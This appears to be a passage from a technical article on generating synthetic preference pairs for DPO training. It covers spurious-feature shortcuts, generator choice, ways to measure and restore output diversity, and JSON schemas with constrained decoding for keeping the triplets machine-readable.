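$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones has its starting probability multiplied by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ before rescaling. DPO can therefore go well beyond what the chosen responses contain, as it did with the headings. The same formula suggests why a worse rejected response may add little. If the chosen generator almost never writes a certain kind of bad answer, that answer ends up with very little probability, regardless of which bad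 answers the rejected generator writes most often.

The exponent amplifies spurious features just as much. If 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected responses contain bullet points, and the two groups don't differ in any other way, the best solution multiplies the odds of bullet points by $21^{10}$, or about 17 trillion. Training normally stops far short of this but moves in that direction.

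A wider gap between chosen and rejected responses helps more on some reasoning tests than on others. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, always taking the rejected responses from the same 3B model. Using stronger models to generate the chosen responses made little difference to the trained model's mathematics scores but steadily improved its results on science and programming. The chosen responses got better as the gap widened, so this experiment can't separate the effect of a wider gap from the effect of better chosen responses.

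In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, the correctness of the final answers mattered less than one might expect. They compared pairs with every combination of right and wrong final answers, all from one generator. Accuracy on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen response was wrong and the rejected one right. They attribute the gains to differences in the quality of the reasoning. But because accuracy rose even with seemingly backward labels, some of the benefit could also come from DPO training in general. A run with random labels would help test this.

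Together, these results suggest that chosen responses should be clearly but only moderately better than rejected ones. Chosen responses should be at least close to the trained model's level, and rejected responses should be no better than that level.

### One pair of generators or many?

The delta learning recipe failed when Curci and colleagues tried it on a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B-SFT. The model's average over four benchmarks started at 38.75%. The original dataset, which used many models and a judge, raised it by 4.80 points. Five datasets that each used a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best raised it by only 0.67. Across their experiments, models learned to rank the chosen response above the rejected one far more reliably on single-pair data, with a difference of about 27%. Benchmark scores did not improve to match, so Curci and colleagues conclude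 that the models were learning shortcuts.

Another possible cause is that some of the rejected responses were too good. In two of the five datasets, they came from OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which scores 67.5% on GSM8K, while the model in training scored 51.9%. In a third, they came from Gemma 2 9B, which is even stronger. All three datasets lowered the average, while the two with rejected responses from Qwen3-0.6B raised it slightly. This fits Geng and colleagues' warning about pairs that are too strong, but it doesn't explain most of the 4.80 points.

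Curci and colleagues then tested whether variety alone would help. They mixed responses from nine models and labeled them by each model's benchmark results, without a judge. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.82 points with single pairs to 2.00, still well below the 3.83 from the original data. Two other models improved by less, and one declined slightly. However, most of the nine models weren't in the single pairs, so the test changed the choice of models as well as the variety. When they mixed only the models from the single pairs, the four trained models' gains changed by −0.04 to +0.39 points. Variety probably helps, but the judge and the choice of models seem to account for much of the original dataset's advantage.

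Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *More is Less*, where they found that data from several models made safety training worse. They built pairs for 10,000 safety prompts in different ways and trained six models on them with DPO. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o gave the answer the worst harm rating. The table shows results for three of the models, and lower is better.

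| How the pairs were made | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer chosen, own answer rejected | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Larger open model's answer chosen, own answer rejected | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Best and worst answers from eleven models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 16% | 3% | 29% |

The contradiction is mostly in terminology. In the last row, which Wang and colleagues call single-model data, the trained model writes both responses and a reward model picks the better one. Any sample can be chosen or rejected, so the model's habits don't predict the label unless the reward model scores them higher. Their worst "multi-model" data always takes the chosen response from one model and the rejected response from another, which Curci and colleagues would call a single pair. Both groups got their worst results when all the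 chosen responses came from one model and all the rejected ones from another, as did D'Oosterlinck and colleagues when they paired GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers with Llama's.

The training results support this reading. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected responses almost perfectly. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that were very hard to separate also produced less safe models, perhaps because the responses differed too little in safety for the model to learn from them.

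It is less clear why answers from eleven models still gave worse results than the model's own. If the reward model usually picks answers from the same few safe models, those models' habits will again correlate with the label, but *More is Less* doesn't test this. The effect also seems specific to safety, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 56% and 58% on general benchmarks with every method.

Removing shortcuts by hand didn't work. When a dataset paired human-chosen responses with the model's own answers as the rejected responses, harmful requests succeeded 51% of the time. Matching the average lengths of the two sides lowered this to 49%. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses gave 53%. The trained model was therefore not relying mainly on any one of these three differences.

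### Cancelling a shortcut without naming it

Two recent methods don't require the developer to know what the spurious feature is. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) applies one of them to models that have just learned new facts from a set of documents. The chosen response is a reference answer, and the rejected response is the model's own answer to the same question. On one of the paper's two tests, about two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Standard DPO makes these correct answers less likely too.

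The method uses a judge to find the pairs that differ only in style, then swaps their chosen and rejected labels. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each swapped pair gets the weight $w = p/(1-p)$. For example, if two out of five pairs differ factually, $p$ is 0.4 and $w$ is 2/3. The two factual pairs push the model towards the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the three swapped pairs push it away with a total strength of 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the effects of style cancel, at least at the start of training. Dropping the three style-only pairs instead would leave the two factual pairs still pushing the model towards the reference style.

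The tests used QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about long stories, and AToKE, which has questions about facts that change over time. The model had to answer the QuALITY questions from memory.

| Training | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Standard DPO | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

The AToKE result is more convincing. It comes from a single training run, but two other base models showed the same pattern. The QuALITY figures are for each method's best checkpoint, and over three runs the debiased model averaged 58.6% with a standard deviation of 1.75. Yamamoto and Kawahara also report that dropping the style-only pairs instead of swapping them cut the score to 55.8%. But that run used a higher learning rate, at which the full method reached only 56.6%, so the difference at the same learning rate is less than one point.

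The cancellation assumes that the style difference is about the same in every pair. That is reasonable here, because all the reference answers follow one template and one model writes all the rejected ones. It would be less reasonable if the responses came from many generators. A related approach, tie training, adds pairs of responses that are equal in quality but differ in spurious features, and labels them at random. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses which ties to use when the training budget is limited, based on how each affects the model's reliance on spurious features.

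Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, take a response that failed its original prompt and write a new prompt for which it is the right answer. In one example, the user asks which country has the world's largest clock and wants the answer in Ukrainian, with several formatting rules. The model instead gives a coherent answer about the world's largest country. For the original prompt, a corrected response is chosen and the failed one is rejected. A teacher model then writes a second prompt that asks for the largest country by area, which reverses the labels.

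Most failures were simpler, such as a wrong paragraph count or a missing keyword. The trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, wrote both the failures and the corrections with hints from Gemini 3.1 Pro, producing 1,443 ordinary pairs. The researchers excluded factual errors and unsafe or incomplete answers from the reversal, since no honest prompt would make those correct, and ended up with 282 reverse pairs. In a blind check of 200 new prompts written for testing, people agreed with the reversed label 99% of the time.

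After DPO on the ordinary pairs alone, the model almost always preferred the corrected response, whatever the prompt. On held-out examples with the new prompts, it ranked the failed response higher only 6.8% of the time. Adding the reverse pairs raised that rate to 62.3% without hurting its rankings under the original prompts. Duplicating 282 ordinary pairs made no difference, and mechanically reversing the broken rules in the original prompts raised the rate to only 32.9%.

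Including the reverse pairs also improved the model's answers. On Multi-IF, which tests instruction following over several turns in eight languages, training on ordinary pairs alone lowered the score from 77.8% to 76.4%, while including the reverse pairs raised it to 79.2%. On IFBench, another instruction-following test, ordinary pairs alone increased the average answer length from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, compared with 2,565 when the reverse pairs were included. However, an earlier checkpoint trained only on ordinary pairs had the best IFBench score, at 36.2% against 35.5% with the reverse pairs.

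The accuracy formula suggests that this works because, when the same two responses appear once in each order, any feature of the responses alone predicts the label exactly half the time, so the model has to read the prompt to do better. Only about one in five ordinary pairs had a reversed partner. If a feature predicted 80% of the ordinary labels, adding the reverse pairs would lower its accuracy to about 70%. More reverse pairs would lower it further, but when the researchers raised their number from about 20 to 30 per 100 ordinary pairs, the IFBench score fell to 32.8%, below the 33.6% the model scored before training.

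## Why do generated pairs come out alike, and what restores variety?

Generated pairs can repeat one another even when their labels are correct. A developer who asks a generator for 10,000 triplets like the dense-loaf one may get hundreds of questions about failed baking. The responses can also be alike, for instance if every chosen one opens with a diagnosis followed by a numbered list. Even when the questions and answers vary, the rejected responses may all have the same flaw.

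Repeated flaws are the hardest of these to notice. If a dataset covered 10,000 different topics but every rejected response was too short, DPO could fit every pair by making the model write more, without teaching it to avoid false claims or answer the user's question. If only a quarter of the rejected responses were too short and the rest had flaws unrelated to length, always picking the longer response would be right on that quarter and about half of the rest, or about 62.5% of all pairs, so the model would have to learn something else as well.

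In real datasets, length alone can predict nearly every label. In the QuALITY pairs that Yamamoto and Kawahara used for style-debiased DPO, the rejected response was longer than the chosen one 98% to 99.5% of the time. Length mattered much less in *PIKA* (2025), which reports a length check on 5,000 prompts where a reward model chose among five responses to each. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones on average, and the longest of the five was chosen for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference.

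A repeated flaw can also harm responses to other prompts. Wang and colleagues, who wrote the reverse pairs, argue that if a sensible kind of response appears only as rejected, the model may become less likely to give it even where it would be useful. For example, a short answer suits a user who wants to know the boiling point of water, even though it is wrong for the dense loaf.

### Why a generator repeats itself

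Most generators are chat models, and the training that made them helpful also made their output less varied. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of this to people's preference for familiar text. Across 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct, they found that the raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

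Suppose, then, that the reward is a response's true quality $r_{\text{true}}$ plus $\alpha$ times its log-probability under the reference model. The best solution to the penalised objective becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Equally good answers have the same exponential, so only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, $\gamma$ is 2, which favours the more typical answers exactly as sampling at temperature 0.5 would.

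*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised training can leave a model with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data. The evidence that preference training reduces variety is more consistent.

Separate calls make the problem worse because no call has the earlier outputs in its context. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet 100 times to name a US state, it answered California 95 times and named only one other state. Younger and colleagues suspected the same problem in the Stanford project, where GPT-4o wrote each prompt independently.

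The format of the input matters too. Chat software wraps each message in a template, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five chat models on nine tasks, comparing the full template with the bare instruction. They sampled all responses at temperature 1, and for six of the tasks, each model wrote ten responses to each of 512 prompts.

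To measure variety, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between responses to the same prompt. These are the scores for completing short everyday stories:

| Model | Full template | Bare instruction |
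|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.192 | 0.385 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 0.392 | 0.555 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.176 | 0.374 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.211 | 0.467 |
| Phi 3.5 mini Instruct | 0.260 | 0.372 |

The bare instruction gave more varied output than the templated one in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the difference. Asking for creativity inside the template didn't remove the difference. In a separate run with a smaller Llama model, asking for creativity raised the story score from 0.199 to 0.226, compared with 0.377 for the bare instruction.

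Dropping the template can hurt performance, though. Yun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a template and tested it without one. Its score fell from 39.4% to 23.9% on grade-school mathematics and from 30.9% to 16.5% on following explicit instructions, although it rose on a programming test. A model trained without a template from the start did well on the first two tests, so the loss seems to come from the mismatch between training and testing. Some of the extra variety may come from responses that fail to do the task. None of these experiments used preference pairs, but a generator that writes pairs through a chat template would be restricted in the same way, and asking for JSON might narrow its answers further.

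### Do different models give different answers?

Using several generators may not restore variety, because different models can also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests from real users. For a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

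For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such responses usually answer different requests, so low similarity is expected. They searched the original data for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

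Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses included a river. The river is a very old metaphor, and without a matched sample of human answers, we can't tell whether people would be more original. The repetition matters to a developer making pairs either way. Adding a second generator may introduce different habits, which can weaken shortcuts, but it may not add many new ideas.

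### What the measures miss

Embedding similarity is the most common measure of variety, but it reflects topic and style as well as ideas, so two responses can score 0.8 without making the same point.

Another measure, distinct-n, is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. It misses repeated ideas that are worded differently, so two paraphrases of the same advice can score as highly as two separate pieces of advice. The result also depends on n. Zhang and colleagues had models play one side of a conversation about donating to charity. With single words, their prompting method scored 0.269 and people scored 0.419. With three-word sequences, it scored 0.924 and people scored 0.892, which makes the models look slightly more varied than people.

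Cluster coverage counts how many groups of similar responses a dataset contains, or how many items it includes from a list of known answers. A list works for prompts about US states, but not for prompts asking for advice about bread. Without a list, the count depends heavily on the clustering method. Schaeffer and colleagues clustered the same metaphors with three methods and got 22 to 41, 6 to 17, and 4 to 23 clusters per topic. The count also treats a group with one response the same as a group with hundreds.

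A better summary is the effective number of groups, which takes their sizes into account:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of responses in group $i$. Four equally common groups give 4, and less even shares give a lower number.

Developers usually apply these measures to prompts or responses separately, which can't show that every rejected response has the same flaw. They could instead have a model name the main flaw in each rejected response from a sample, then calculate the effective number of flaws. If 70% of the responses are too short and three other flaws account for 10% each, the effective number is about 2.6. This is only as reliable as the model's labels, but it measures the difference between the two responses in each pair.

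### Changing the prompt from call to call

When identical prompts produce similar outputs, the simplest remedy is to put something different in each prompt. Dong and colleagues did this with random keywords when generating user prompts for SynPO. They first trained a model to reconstruct existing prompts from three keywords, two from the prompt and one from an unrelated prompt, so that it learned to ignore keywords that didn't fit. To generate a new prompt, they gave the model three keywords from a random paragraph of web text. The 50,000 prompts they produced this way in each round were less similar to one another than the prompts in three existing datasets.

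Dong and colleagues then tested the prompts by generating preference pairs for 20,000 prompts from each source, training Llama-3-8B on the pairs for one round, and measuring its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Self-Instruct is an older method in which a model writes new prompts from examples.

| Source of the prompts | Pairs made by rewriting | Best and worst of five samples |
|---|---|---|
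| UltraFeedback | 23.8% | 7.8% |
| Self-Instruct | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| Random keywords | 24.3% | 9.2% |
| Keywords and UltraFeedback mixed | 23.4% | 14.2% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the half-point lead over UltraFeedback to the greater variety, but the test has only 805 prompts, so the lead could easily be chance. Without the length correction, UltraFeedback was ahead in the first column, by 25.6% to 24.5%. The safer conclusion is that keywords supply as many prompts as needed with no measurable loss of quality. Keywords don't directly affect how the two responses to a prompt differ.

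Personas are another way to vary the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings spread in more directions, with the measure rising from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of responses too unclear to assign to one idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Quality may have fallen too, but the researchers didn't measure it. They used the same persona in every call. Drawing a new one each time, as Banerjee and colleagues did, might help more, though Banerjee and colleagues' results still stopped improving as they added pairs.

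With an attribute list, the developer can control the flaws as well as the topics. For each call, the program might draw one of 50 topics, one of five kinds of user and one of eight flaws, which gives 2,000 combinations. The list of flaws could include ignoring a stated constraint, answering a slightly different question and giving correct advice in an unusable order. Some combinations won't make sense, such as a factual error in a purely imaginative poem, and forcing them produces strange pairs. No one seems to have tested how the number of flaws affects the trained model. The closest evidence is Shen and colleagues' finding that naming the aspects to change produced better reward models.

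Rotating the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt works in a similar way. With four fixed demonstrations, every call has the same examples in its context. With four drawn from a pool of 500, the number of possible sets is

$$\binom{500}{4} = \frac{500\times 499\times 498\times 497}{4\times 3\times 2\times 1} \approx 2.6\ \text{billion}$$

The 2.6 billion possible sets may yield fewer distinct outputs, because the generator can write much the same pair after many different sets. Over 10,000 calls, each demonstration also appears about 80 times. If all 500 rejected examples are too short, rotating them won't vary the flaw.

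It is also harder to keep bad examples out of a large pool. If 5% of the examples are bad, about 19% of the prompts contain at least one bad example. The 500 examples should therefore have different flaws, and a smaller pool that someone has read carefully may be better. Rotation plausibly helps with preference pairs, but it seems untested on them.

### Asking for several answers at once

Generating several answers in a single call can avoid repetition, because the model has the earlier answers in context as it writes the later ones. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, the model also gives a probability with each answer. They argue that the most typical response to a request for one joke about coffee is a particular joke, while the most typical response to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities includes many different jokes. The prompt can also limit answers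 to those with probabilities below a threshold, and lowering the threshold increased variety in their tests.

They compared this with requesting one answer per call and requesting a plain list of five. For jokes on 100 topics, they scored quality with a judge model and diversity with embeddings, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Diversity: one / list / with probabilities | Quality: one / list / with probabilities |
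|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17.4 / 51.2 / 60.2 | 84.4 / 88.0 / 84.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0 / 58.0 / 60.2 | 84.3 / 83.3 / 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 / 58.6 / 62.6 | 81.4 / 77.8 / 79.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8 / 53.0 / 56.8 | 84.3 / 78.1 / 76.4 |

Most of the gain came from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. The loss in quality ranged from nothing for Claude to eight points for Llama. Zhang and colleagues also warn that quality falls if one call produces too many answers.

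Asking the model for probabilities may not help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that a plain request for all possible answers works about as well or better. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them with the plain request, when allowed up to 100 answers, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Much of that gap came from placing the verbalized sampling instruction in the system prompt, since coverage was 87.2% when it was in the user's message.

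In Zhang and colleagues' experiment most relevant to preference pairs, GPT-4.1 had to write plausible but incorrect solutions to 50 grade-school mathematics problems, ten for each. When each call asked for one solution, only 34% were actually incorrect, and most of those made the same mistake. Labeling every solution incorrect because the prompt asked for incorrect ones would therefore have made about two-thirds of the labels wrong. Asking for a plain list of solutions raised the incorrect share to 65%, and verbalized sampling raised it to 74%, or 89% when the model reasoned first.

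They then trained a model on 1,000 correct solutions and 1,000 supposedly incorrect ones. This raised the probability of the correct solutions and lowered that of the others. Unlike DPO, it treated each solution separately.

| Training data | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 34.1% |
| Plus wrong solutions, one per call | 34.4% |
| Plus wrong solutions, plain list | 33.4% |
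| Plus wrong solutions, verbalized sampling | 36.6% |
| Plus wrong solutions, verbalized sampling with reasoning | 36.8% |

The variety of mistakes may not explain the difference in results, because the methods also differed in how many of their solutions were actually wrong. Unless the researchers removed the correct solutions, training on the single-call set mostly discouraged right answers. The best result is also only about 1.4 standard errors above the result of training on correct solutions alone, if we treat the 1,319 test problems as independent samples for each model.

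The same researchers have stronger evidence from supervised training, where the generator wrote new mathematics questions and a different model solved them. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions that GPT-4.1 wrote one at a time lowered its average accuracy on three tests from 40.7% to 34.5%. From the same starting point, accuracy rose to 42.1% with questions from plain lists and to 45.5% with questions from verbalized sampling. For preference pairs, this supports generating user prompts several at a time, but it is little evidence about how to generate the responses.

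### Temperature and near-duplicates

Raising the temperature is a weak remedy for a chat model, though it adds no cost per call. Yun and colleagues found that it increased variety much less with a chat template than without one. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which keeps the text coherent by excluding tokens whose probability is far below that of the top token. Even so, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

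Higher temperatures can also make labels less accurate. Suppose contrasting prompts produce responses whose average quality differs by 2, and a higher temperature raises the standard deviation within each prompt from 1 to 1.5. If quality is normally distributed, the share of wrong labels rises from about 8% to 17%.

One way to restore variety is to add randomness to the idea but not to the wording. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method that samples a short plan at temperature 1.2, then writes the response from that plan in a second call at the default temperature. In a preference pair, the plan could specify the rejected response's flaw. This takes an extra call, and a poor plan can still spoil the response.

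The developer can remove near-duplicates after generation. A program usually compares each new prompt's embedding with those of the prompts already kept, and drops the new prompt if the similarity is above a threshold. If this removes 40% of the pairs, the developer has to generate about 1.7 pairs for each one kept. Removing duplicates also can't add topics or flaws that the generator never produced.

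The threshold needs care, since a cutoff of 0.8 would treat 20% to 32% of Schaeffer and colleagues' different-idea pairs as duplicates. An alternative is to select for rarity, as in DivPO, which the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as selecting training responses that are both good and unusual. With either approach, the program should compare whole triplets. Wang and colleagues' reverse pairs reuse the same two responses with a new prompt, so a filter that checked only the responses would delete them.

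## How are the two responses kept machine-readable?

Before a program can compare triplets or train on them, it has to find the prompt and the two responses in the generator's output. JSON makes this easy for short, plain text because each triplet is a set of named fields between braces, with each text in double quotation marks. Code is harder to store this way. An answer showing how to print each line of a file in Python, for example, will contain quotation marks and line breaks. In JSON, an unescaped quotation mark ends the text and a raw line break inside it is not allowed, so the generator has to write `\"` and `\n` instead, and a single missed escape can make the whole record unreadable.

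Several other things can go wrong too:

| What the generator does | What the program finds |
|---|---|
| Adds a remark such as "Here is your pair:" | Text that isn't valid JSON |
| Forgets to escape a quotation mark in code | A response that ends early, then a syntax error |
| Reaches the token limit | A record that breaks off |
| Leaves out or renames a field | Valid JSON, but nothing under the expected name |
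| Puts each response in the other's field | A normal-looking record with the wrong label |
| Returns an empty text | A normal-looking record with nothing to train on |
| Refuses | An apology instead of a record, or inside one of its fields |

Swapped responses, empty texts and apologies inside a field can enter the training data unnoticed because, unlike a syntax error, they don't stop the program.

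Syntax errors can be very common when only the prompt specifies the format. The GDELT Project's *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* describes trying to divide news coverage into separate stories. With some versions of the prompt, as many as half of the JSON objects were invalid, and a growing library of cleaning routines didn't solve the problem. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, trailing commas and truncated JSON accounted for 39% of errors when the schema was only in the prompt. Neither project generated preference pairs, but pairs in JSON must follow the same syntax.

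### Named keys, tags and JSON mode

The simplest method is to name the fields in the prompt and ask for nothing else. This works with any model and guarantees nothing.

Alternatively, the prompt can tell the generator to put each response between tags, such as `<chosen>` and `</chosen>`. The program then extracts the text between them and ignores any remarks outside. Quotation marks and line breaks need no escaping, so code comes through unchanged. Tags therefore suit long or code-heavy responses. But the generator can still omit a closing tag, and a response about XML might contain one of the tags, though a more unusual tag name makes such a clash unlikely.

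JSON mode is a setting that restricts the model's output to valid JSON. It prevents stray remarks and bad escaping, but it doesn't control the fields, so the model could return `{"colour": "blue"}`, which is valid JSON but can't be used as a triplet. The prompt must still ask for JSON. Without that instruction, the model may write blank space until it reaches the token limit, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*.

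Enforcing a schema also determines which fields the output contains. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compares schema enforcement, JSON syntax enforcement alone, and no enforcement on 100 tasks, each with its own schema and one correct answer. For every model tested, enforcing the schema gave the most correct answers and no enforcement gave the fewest.

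### A schema for a triplet

JSON Schema is a standard language for describing which fields a JSON record must have and what each may contain. A schema for a triplet can be very short:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "question":    { "type": "string" },
    "good_answer": { "type": "string" },
    "bad_answer":  { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["question", "good_answer", "bad_answer"],
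  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The record must contain all three fields, each field must hold text, and no other fields may appear. Here is a valid record:

```json
{
  "question": "How do I print each line of notes.txt in Python?",
  "good_answer": "Loop over the file:\n\nwith open(\"notes.txt\") as f:\n    for line in f:\n        print(line, end=\"\")",
  "bad_answer": "Open the file and print it:\n\nwith open(\"notes.txt\") as f:\n    print(f)"
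}
```

The bad answer runs without an error but prints a description of the file object instead of the file's lines. The good answer contains four line breaks and four quotation marks that need escaping, and a mistake in escaping any of them would make the record invalid.

Training libraries expect particular column names, so the program renames the fields:

```python
row = {
    "prompt":   record["question"],
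    "chosen":   record["good_answer"],
    "rejected": record["bad_answer"],
}
```

By this point the program has turned the escape sequences back into ordinary quotation marks and line breaks, so the model trains on normal code and no JSON.

Data for chat models must also be put in a conversational format. In the version described in Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, each column holds a list of messages, each with a role and a text. The question is a user message and the two answers are assistant messages. Some datasets have no prompt column and repeat the prompt at the start of both responses. Hugging Face recommends a separate prompt column for DPO and repeating the prompt in both responses for training a reward model, and provides functions that convert one format to the other.

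Developers often save the triplets as JSONL, with one JSON object on each line. The program can then add each triplet as it arrives, and a damaged line affects only one triplet.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the generator is writing. Software known as a grammar engine first converts the schema into rules for what may come next at any point in the output. It then repeats these steps:

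1. The engine works out which tokens the schema allows next, given the text so far. This list is the mask.
2. The language model gives every possible token a probability, as usual.
3. The engine sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It samples a token and adds it to the text. The loop ends when the record is complete and the model produces its end token.

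If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $m(t)$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

$$p'(t) = \frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_s m(s)\,p(s)}$$

Suppose the generator has written "Loop over the file:" in the good answer and is considering four tokens:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A raw line break | 0.50 | No | 0 |
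| The escape sequence `\n` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.60 |
| The word "with" | 0.15 | Yes | 0.30 |
| A closing quotation mark | 0.05 | Yes | 0.10 |

The mask removes half of the probability, so the engine divides the remaining probabilities by 0.5. The escape sequence, which is the correct choice, becomes the most likely one. But the chance of a closing quotation mark also doubles, to 10%. If the engine samples that token, the good answer becomes "Loop over the file:", which satisfies the schema but is too incomplete to be useful. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) identifies the same kind of gap between valid structure and correct meaning.

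### What the providers guarantee

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all enforce schemas on their models' output. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that an August 2024 version of GPT-4o matched complicated schemas 100% of the time, while an older GPT-4 did so less than 40% of the time. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand such schemas, so enforcement doesn't explain the whole difference. Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025 and general availability in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

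The guarantees don't cover truncation or refusals. A record that reaches the token limit still breaks off in the middle. OpenAI returns a refusal in a separate field. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, the reply gives "refusal" as its stop reason, and the developer still pays for the tokens. The program should check these signals before it reads the record. It should also count refusals separately, since a prompt that asks for a harmful rejected response may produce many of them, and repeating the call may not help.

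An empty response satisfies a schema that requires only a string. JSON Schema can set a minimum length with `minLength`, but Anthropic doesn't support that keyword. It is also missing from the string constraints that OpenAI lists as supported, and from those in Google's *Structured outputs*. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries move the keyword into the field's description before sending the schema, so the model still receives it. Some then check the finished record against the original schema. Google advises developers to validate the values, because a record can fit the schema and still be wrong.

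The order of the fields matters if a developer wants to randomise which response comes first. OpenAI's models follow the order in the schema, and so do Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Anthropic's models write required fields in schema order, then any optional ones. The first call with a new schema is slower, but Anthropic keeps the compiled version for 24 hours after its last use, so alternating between two schemas, one for each order, adds little delay.

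Developers who run their own models often use vLLM, an open-source program for serving them. According to vLLM's *Structured Outputs*, the program uses the XGrammar or Guidance engine and can enforce a JSON schema, a fixed set of choices, a text pattern or a custom grammar. It can also enforce a schema only between chosen tags and leave the rest of the output free. *Structured Outputs* recommends describing the schema in the prompt as well, since enforcing the schema can force the field name `bad_answer` but doesn't specify what kind of answer belongs there.

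### Do the engines support the schema, and how fast are they?

An engine may reject a schema, or accept it and fail to enforce part of it. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas from public code, web services and other real uses, and tested six engines on most of them. The table shows the share of schemas that an engine accepted and then satisfied in its output.

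| Engine | Function calls | Easy GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (schema in the prompt) | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% |

The first five rows use the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B. OpenAI and Google ran their own models, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Both companies rejected most of the harder schemas, but when OpenAI accepted one from GitHub, the output satisfied it 92% to 100% of the time. Outlines often exceeded the test's time limits of 40 seconds to prepare a schema and another 40 to generate the output. Google has since added several schema features, so its figures are probably out of date.

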